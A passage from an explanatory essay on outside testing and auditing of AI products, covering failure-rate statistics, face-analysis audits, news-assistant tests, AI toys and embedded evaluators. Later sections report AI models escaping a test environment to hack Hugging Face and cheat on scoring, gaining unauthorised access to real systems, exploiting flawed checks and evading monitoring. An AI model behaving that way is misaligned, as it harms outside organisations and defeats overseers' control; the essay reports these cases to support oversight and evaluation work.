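The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. If the model always answers a given question in the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the highest plausible rate is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Most cases fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is:

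*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of times the tester asks each question and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 trials give about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to about 0.55 percent.

The trials also have to resemble real use, because testers learn little about long conversations in Bengali from three thousand short questions in English. The scoring has to be accurate too. If the person or model marking the answers misses half the failures, the highest plausible failure rate doubles.

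A low average failure rate is even less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A provider may be able to detect that many attempts and suspend the account, but it can do neither when the attacker is running downloaded weights.

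Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who can see a model's token probabilities can estimate its behaviour more precisely from fewer samples. If the failure is a one-word answer, for example, the tester can read its probability directly instead of asking thousands of times until it appears. This works with downloaded weights and with the minority of APIs that return probabilities. It works less well for long answers, because the same harmful advice can be worded in too many ways for the tester to add up all their probabilities.

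## What companies did after outsiders published results

Someone who tests a model without an agreement can publish its failures but can't order the company to fix them. Companies have mainly responded by correcting the product, disputing the test, retaliating (for example, by suing the tester or closing their account), or doing nothing that outsiders can see. Inaction is hard to confirm because a company can change a hosted model without announcing it. Outsiders have to test the product again to find out whether it has changed, but they still won't know why.

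### Face analysis before and after publication

The best-designed evidence predates today's chatbots. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its product Face++. The researchers ran the tests in May 2017, using the APIs on sale to software developers.

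Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's service was wrong about 34.7 percent of them, compared with 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men.

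In December 2017 the researchers sent each company a copy of the paper that didn't name any company. The New York Times named all three about seven weeks later. Security researchers follow a similar sequence when they report software flaws, so that a company has time to act but can't prevent publication.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had neither tested nor named. The table gives error rates in percent.

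| Company | Named in 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days from the private warning, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

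### What the comparison can prove

The named companies' services clearly improved on this test. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, and with about 270 photographs of women in that group, chance can't plausibly explain drops that large. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies hadn't improved results for one group by making them much worse for others.

It is harder to prove that publication caused the improvement. The best evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. But face analysis was improving quickly at the time, so the companies might have made some of these gains anyway.

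The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it first appears, because nobody had run the same test on their services in 2017. In August 2018 their error rates were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which fits the idea that naming a company makes it act. But Amazon's overall error rate could have fallen from 20 percent to 8.7 percent over the same period, which would be a larger improvement than any of the named companies made. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they couldn't compare rates of improvement, but still concluded that the audit had been much more effective for the companies it targeted.

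The researchers also chose the two extra companies for specific reasons rather than at random: Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study, and Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police. A stronger study would test every company first, name a random half of them, and test them all again before naming the rest. But customers of the unnamed companies would have to wait longer to learn about the errors, which would be hard to justify if the product could seriously harm someone.

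A better score on this task also does not show that a company has fixed its other products. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms, most of the industry, could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

In June 2020, during the US protests over racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its service for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners and members of Congress had cited *Gender Shades* in the years before, so the study may have contributed, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

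### News answers from four assistants

The evidence about the effects of the largest recent test of this kind is much weaker. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

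271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at each answer's accuracy, sources and context, and at whether it separated opinion from fact or added opinions that the source didn't contain. A problem was "significant" if, for example, it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
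|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included links that didn't support the claim and answers with no links. Significant factual errors were less common, at 20 percent. In one, Copilot named Francis as the current pope but also gave the correct date of his death.

The testers had an interest in the result, since broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use their journalism where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Many normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted those blocks during the test. This may have made the answers better than what users usually get.

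The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025, naming the same four assistants. In the BBC's own results from the two tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on this 14-point fall is about eight points either way, so the improvement was probably real. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance.

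Two changes in method make the improvement harder to measure. The first test used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which could easily have made the later answers worse. But the broadcasters had to agree on the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

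It's even less clear whether the BBC's first report contributed to the improvement. All four companies were updating their products for many reasons, and the BBC had no assistant that the report hadn't named to compare them with. The EBU credited the companies with some progress but said they had not made these errors a priority.

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. At a United Nations event in July 2026, it still cited the 2025 figures when calling for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figures were more than a year old and described products that had since changed.

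### Six voice-cloning services

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a much smaller test of whether someone could clone a person's voice without consent. Its testers tried six services with existing recordings of one employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box confirming they had the right to use the voice.

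Resemble AI and Descript asked for more than the other services did. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing an earlier recording from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, which Consumer Reports thought people could also easily evade.

Testing one voice was enough to check whether a safeguard existed, though it is a small sample. If a service required the testers only to tick a box, it probably requires the same of everyone. The test didn't measure how convincing the copies were or how often criminals use these services.

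In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published with the results, Consumer Reports asked the companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent. It also asked for stronger enforcement of consumer protection laws, which services with so few safeguards might be breaking. The group's evidence could help an agency enforce those laws.

This test is unusually easy to repeat because anyone can sign up, upload a recording of a consenting colleague and see what the service asks for. A company can add a consent check at any time, so without a new test, readers can't be sure that the 2025 result still holds for these services.

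### A teddy bear loses its chatbot

The fastest response to any of these tests came from a company that hadn't made the product. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy safety report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys costing $97 to $199. One couldn't stay connected to the internet, so they tested the other three: Grok, a rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's chatbot); Miko 3, a small robot; and Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy.

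The testers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects, whether it would discuss adult subjects and how it felt about their leaving. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and others ten minutes to an hour in, because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They consulted child development experts but didn't test the toys with children or give the toys numerical scores. They described the published answers as only a sample, since the toys didn't always answer a question the same way.

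Grok and Miko 3 refused most of the questions about dangerous objects, though Miko 3, set for a five-year-old user, told testers where to look for matches. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In longer conversations, it discussed sex explicitly and introduced new sexual subjects. The testers had raised the subject of sex first, and Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child probably wouldn't ask in the same way.

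FoloToy's AI teddy bear, Kumma, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Before publication, OpenAI told the testers that its rules required customers to keep minors safe and that it monitored for violations. Within days of the report's release in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies," a spokesperson told NPR (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit of the whole range, according to *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.

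FoloToy and OpenAI acted within days of PIRG's report, and there is little doubt that the report caused their response. PIRG had no power over FoloToy, but OpenAI did, because the toy depended on its model. Similarly, university engineers found Volkswagen's excess emissions, but it was regulators who had power over the company.

OpenAI had limited power over the toy, though. Kumma's owners could choose other companies' models, and the bear gave the testers its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when it was running a model from the French company Mistral. If FoloToy had kept selling the bear with a different model, OpenAI's suspension might have changed little. When the faulty product is ChatGPT itself, no supplier can suspend OpenAI's access to the model.

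Kumma, a chatbot-powered toy bear, was back on sale by December 2025. PIRG found that it no longer taught children how to light matches or discussed the sexual subject that had received the most attention, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is good evidence that those problems were corrected, but it doesn't show how the bear would answer questions that PIRG hadn't published.

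### When a company's numbers differ

IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by correcting its service and, in effect, disputing the findings. It ran its own version of the test on the new service and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent for the same group.

Most of the gap probably came from how IBM and the researchers counted answers. The service gave each answer with a confidence score. IBM included only answers with a score above 99 percent, while the researchers took whichever gender had the higher score as the answer. IBM's figure could be useful to a customer who discarded the less certain answers, but a customer who used every answer would see results closer to the researchers' figure. Readers who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

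When Anthropic objected to the use of its API in the 2026 voting test, it was also disputing what the testers had measured. Such an objection may be plausible, but to show that testers are wrong, a company has to identify the answers they marked incorrectly, or repeat their questions in the right version of the product and get clearly different results.

Testers can make their results easier to check by publishing their questions and answers. Outsiders could find the flaw in the 2023 prime number test of GPT-4 because its questions were public. A company could do the same checking, often with better records of what its product was doing at the time.

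Some companies retaliated against testers, punishing them without showing that they had made a mistake. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Midjourney suspended an artist who had criticized it. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy was not retaliation, because it affected the toy maker and not the testers. Retaliation may be undercounted, since researchers who lose their accounts might prefer not to say so publicly.

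### Repairing only the published questions

A company can improve its score with little work by correcting the answers that testers published and leaving similar ones alone. It may not intend to deceive anyone, since engineers who receive a list of failures will naturally start with that list.

Testers can check for this by withholding some questions. For example, a tester could write 400 questions of the same kind, publish a random 200, and later ask all 400 again.

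| Questions | Failure rate in the first test | Failure rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 200 published | 40% | 5% |
| 200 withheld | 40% | 35% |

The product improved by about 5 points on the withheld questions, which is an estimate of its general improvement. It improved by 35 points on the published questions, so about 30 of those points came from fixing answers to questions the company had seen. A change from 40 to 35 percent on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the general improvement could be as large as 14 points, or there may have been none.

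Raji and Buolamwini's retest was partly protected because nobody had given the photographs to the companies or the public between the two tests. But *Gender Shades* explained how to build the collection, and IBM had made its own version. The researchers therefore warned that the services might have improved on this collection in particular, and recommended testing them on other balanced sets of faces.

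Withheld questions are also not fully secret once a tester has sent them to a hosted model, because the provider may keep a record. A tester who downloads a model's weights can run the questions without the developer seeing them. For a hosted model, it is safer to write new questions for each retest, but the new set may be slightly easier or harder. Asking both old and new questions helps separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the provider having seen the old questions.

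A retest can also show an improvement that never happened. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 percent chance of getting any question wrong. A tester who asks 100 questions once will see about 30 failures. If the tester later repeats only those 30, the chatbot will get about 21 right, though it hasn't changed. This matters for products like Kumma, which answered the same question differently on different occasions. Testers can avoid the problem by asking every question several times in both rounds, including those the product got right at first.

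### Whether testers look for striking failures

Testers have reasons to prefer bad news. A campaign group needs attention for its cause, and journalists know that a story about a teddy bear talking about sex will get more readers than a story about one that doesn't. If testers ask many questions and publish only the worst answers, readers can't tell whether a failure is common.

It can be reasonable for a test to look for failures on purpose. PIRG wanted to know whether a toy could say something unsuitable to a child, and one clear example was enough to answer that. Its report, by Murray and colleagues, also included the questions that the other toys refused to answer, so readers could see that Kumma was worse than its competitors. But readers couldn't work out from the report how often an ordinary child would hear such answers.

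The EBU wanted to measure how common problems were, so it chose questions without considering their difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host matches in the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, but 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war did. A different set of 30 ordinary questions could easily have changed the overall result by several percentage points, no matter how many journalists rated the answers.

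Testers sometimes publish favourable results. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly rejected the false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

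This one test doesn't show that testers are unbiased, since groups that find nothing interesting may publish nothing. Testers can make missing results easier to notice by announcing the questions, products and scoring rules in advance, then publishing every result. Instead of the questions themselves, they can share a fingerprint of the question file (a short code calculated from its contents). When they later publish the file, anyone can check that it matches the code.

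### How quickly results become old

The EBU collected its last answers on 10 June 2025 and published its report on 21 October. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, while Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. The report listed both the old and current versions, so readers could see that its ChatGPT results described an earlier model. Coordinating 22 broadcasters and hundreds of journalists takes time, and the EBU acknowledged that testers need faster methods.

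The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried a faster approach in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and balance on civic subjects.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old information as if it were current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. Full Fact published its questions and model answers and plans further reports over the following year.

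Asking a chatbot the same questions every day can show roughly when an answer changed, which a single test can't. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer for five weeks and the right one every day after a report comes out, the report may well have prompted a correction. If it alternates between right and wrong throughout, a tester who checked only twice could easily mistake ordinary variation for a correction. Now that its questions are public, Full Fact will need new ones to tell whether any later improvement extends beyond them.

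The correct answers can change too. Someone who reused the EBU's question about the Pope with a marking guide from before April 2025 would mark the right answer wrong. The EBU avoided this by recording the date of every answer and telling its journalists to judge it by the facts on that day. Anyone who repeats the test has to keep the questions and scoring rules the same but update the correct answers.

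## Questions about models before release and inside the company

Ordinary customers can test a model only after it goes on sale, which is too late to affect the decision to release it. Some models are never sold, or are sold only to customers the developer has vetted. Customers also can't see how a company uses a model internally, including what its staff let the model do and how closely they watch it. These limits have different causes, and testers need different kinds of access to get past them.

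### Timing: testing before the release decision

A late warning can still help if the company hosts the model and can fix or withdraw it, but it does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

A tester with early access can report before a model's release but may not learn much more than a customer would. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic deployed it, using an API and a little extra information from the company. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the limits of the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR concluded it would need more hard tasks to find those limits. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

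Some evidence exists only during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. A customer with the finished model could measure only the final rate. The paper also warns that a model may show signs of scheming (pretending to follow instructions while pursuing another goal) partway through training that may no longer be visible by the end.

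A model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to sell it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a hacking test in January 2026. Anthropic released the finished model the next month and didn't discover the incident until August.

### Availability: models that customers can't buy

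Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. When Anthropic assessed Model 2 in July, outsiders couldn't test it, even by paying for access.

Other models or services are available only to customers whom the developer approves. OpenAI opened its trusted access programme for cyber defence to Hugging Face after the break-in there, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. An approved customer may pay like any other, but the developer has chosen them and could presumably remove them if it disliked how they used the access. A test by such a customer is therefore closer to cooperative testing.

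Restricted access can let testers see behaviour that a public model's safeguards might hide. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI ran the model without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. A customer who ran the same exercise on Fable 5 might have seen only refusals.

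The incident also gives developers a reason to restrict such access, since the test affected outsiders. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in its hacking tests.

### Context: what the Hugging Face break-in showed

In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend.

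The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was using its models internally. The models were taking a hacking test and apparently escaped and broke in to cheat on it. They stole no customer data, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

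A customer couldn't have tested the research model. Questioning ChatGPT also wouldn't have revealed facts about OpenAI's computers and employees, such as what either model could reach from inside the test environment, whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect an escape, or how staff had responded to the earlier warning signs.

Customers might have detected part of the problem. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later investigated the models' behaviour and found that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring worked. A customer can look for similar behaviour in a released model by giving it a programming task with a flawed automatic check and seeing whether it solves the task or exploits the flaw. If it often exploits the flaw, the company has reason to worry about giving it more freedom. But the customer couldn't tell from this result that a particular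 test environment was insecure.

Hugging Face investigated its own side of the break-in by analysing its records with GLM-5.2. It ran the model on its own hardware, so it could reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events without sending the records to another company. But those records couldn't show what had happened inside OpenAI.

Even a company with all the records can miss an incident. After the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, so the January incident with Opus 4.6 wasn't among them. Anthropic found that incident only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Collecting records for an outside review can therefore help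 a company find incidents before the reviewers have read anything.

### What embedded assessments add

Embedded evaluators with employee-like access can compare evidence from a company's systems, staff and documents. For example, an evaluator could run a harmless imitation of a dangerous action to see whether the monitoring system raises an alert. They could then ask the people who review alerts what they would have done, and check the answer against records of past incidents.

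Having evaluators work at the company's offices can also make this access safer. The company can provide the computers and stop them from taking copies away, so it doesn't have to expose its most sensitive systems over the internet.

By September 2026, evaluators had tried this approach at two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Evaluators | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research |
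| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days |
| Task | Try to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | Investigate how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
| Main limits | One evaluator, part of one system, no commitment to repeat the work | No chance to question the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |

METR's evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that would have been very hard to spot without knowing how the company's systems worked. This is good evidence that a single outsider can find problems a company has missed. The evaluator examined only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so the findings don't show how many problems remained.

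The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so they could clear up questions about earlier drafts of their report. They also asked for and received a fuller set of transcripts, but there was too much material for them to read themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR had also studied internal AI use without embedding anyone at most of the companies involved. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their use of AI and how they monitored it. A questionnaire can cover several companies at once, but it gives evaluators less opportunity to check the answers.

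Embedded evaluators still depend heavily on their host. Employees may avoid sensitive subjects when evaluators are present, or discuss them elsewhere. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects a good result. If evaluators stay for years, they may become too friendly with the people they are assessing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and periodic checks by people from the evaluators' organisation who don't work at the company.

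A voluntary system is also unfair to developers that invite evaluators. They risk embarrassment, and a court could order the evaluators to hand over what they found. A competitor that refuses avoids both risks. US nuclear plants can't refuse inspectors, because the nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant.

Kalkar and colleagues make the more basic objection that if evaluation on companies' terms became normal, its purpose would narrow to what developers need. The danger is real, but it is mainly a reason not to rely on embedded evaluators alone. Someone still has to examine the systems that failed at OpenAI, and customers are not able to do that.

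### Commitments and reviews in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators and give them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

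Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or a settled way to pay for them. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

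In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report five days later, but under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

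The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had probably been low in July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

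A customer could have tested some of the abilities behind the first judgement, at least in the released models. But readers of the public report could not know that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. Jurkovic and colleagues could tell them this without publishing the examples.

On 5 November METR published two more documents based on much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

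For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. A customer's test of a public model may answer a smaller question, but anyone can check all the evidence for it.

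### Access that a company can't refuse

Embedded evaluators need an invitation, but the European Commission can demand access under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It doesn't have to buy the model or get the company's consent. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations:

- It wants to check whether a company is obeying the Act, and the information it has already requested isn't enough.
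- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The office may also talk to the company about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request that states the legal basis, reasons and deadline. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

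The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This would make it harder for the company to recognise the test questions and prepare answers, though the model might still recognise a test.

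It is less certain which models these powers cover. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The July rules partly support this, because they let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so a company might dispute a demand to examine one it uses only internally.

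As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission using Article 92 to get access to a model. It has started with the milder power of requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office is still working out how embedded evaluations should operate, and the Commission has invited experts to a workshop on them in January 2027.

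Even if the Commission uses the power, the public may not learn much. The experts it appoints must protect business secrets, and the rules on evaluations don't require a public report.

American states have taken a different approach. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve organisations to verify AI systems, but developers don't have to use these organisations.

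### What later public tests can check

Public tests can't replace any of these investigations. Once a model is on sale, however, independent testers can check some of the claims that its developer and evaluators made before release.

| Claim made before release | What a customer can do later | What the customer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses a certain kind of request | Send new requests of that kind | How the model behaves without its filters |
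| The model stays within its instructions | Give it new tasks with limited permissions | What it does with the permissions that company staff give it |
| The model can't do a certain task | Try to make it succeed | Whether a failure is due to lack of ability, a filter or a poor set-up |
| The company monitors its internal agents well | Nothing useful | Whether the claim is true |

If METR had said that a model couldn't complete a particular two-week research project, one genuine success by a customer would prove METR wrong.

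Later tests can also help show whether the company released the model that evaluators examined. Ordinary customers have no copy of the earlier checkpoint, but an evaluator can save that checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts, along with the settings. After the release, the evaluator can buy ordinary access, run the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers with Gao and colleagues' statistical test. If the test finds a difference, even an innocent one, readers should not assume that the earlier results still apply. The evaluator could also publish the saved answers, if the contract allows, so that others can make the comparison.

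Finally, public tests could show how good evaluators are at predicting what a model will do. Evaluators could publish specific predictions with probabilities before release, such as a 90 percent chance that the product will refuse at least 95 percent of a certain kind of request. Other people could later test each prediction. Weather forecasters use a measure called the Brier score to judge forecasts of this kind:

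score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. Suppose an evaluator makes ten predictions, gives each a 90 percent chance and gets seven right. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and gave every prediction a 50 percent chance would get the same score. If the evaluator had given each one a 70 percent chance, the score would have been 0.21. The evaluator was right most of the time but too confident for the forecasts to be useful.

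Few people, if any, seem to have compared pre-release assessments with later public tests this systematically. METR's November review is similar in one respect, because METR looked back at a judgement Anthropic had made about its July models. But METR needed confidential data to do so.

Predictions about internal use are much harder for outsiders to test. A company might forecast a 1 percent chance of a serious incident among its internal agents in the next year. If the public hears of no incident, the forecast may have been reasonable, or the company may have failed to notice or report one. The January incident with Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months, even by Anthropic.

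### Combining public tests with inside access

Public testers can often show that something is wrong with a product without being able to explain it. Suppose customers find that a chatbot answers many more dangerous questions than its developer reported. Embedded evaluators could find out whether the developer had changed the model after testing it, removed a filter or measured refusals differently. If the developer wouldn't let them look, the AI Office might be able to demand access.

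Evaluators with inside access can also help public testers decide what to look for by saying which versions they tested and which conclusions they are least sure of, even if they cannot publish the details of a weakness.

One organisation could both test public models and review companies from the inside, as METR already does. This would have some advantages, because skilled evaluators are scarce and someone who has worked inside a company will know where its products are likely to fail.

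But the tester's public tests would become less independent, because it could lose its access and would have to keep what it learned confidential. If it had called a model safe before release, it would also be checking its own judgement when it tested that model after release.

Work inside the company could suffer too. Employees may speak less openly to an evaluator who is also looking for publishable failures in their product. The company might share less if it suspected that private conversations were shaping the public tests.

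Working closely with companies could also make it harder for an evaluator to help with a compelled investigation. When the Commission chooses experts under Article 92, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude them, but if most of the best evaluators work for the leading companies, the Commission will have fewer clearly independent people to choose from.

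An organisation that does both jobs can reduce these problems by using separate teams and telling readers which results relied on special access. Outsiders can check its earlier assessments only if it published claims specific enough to test.
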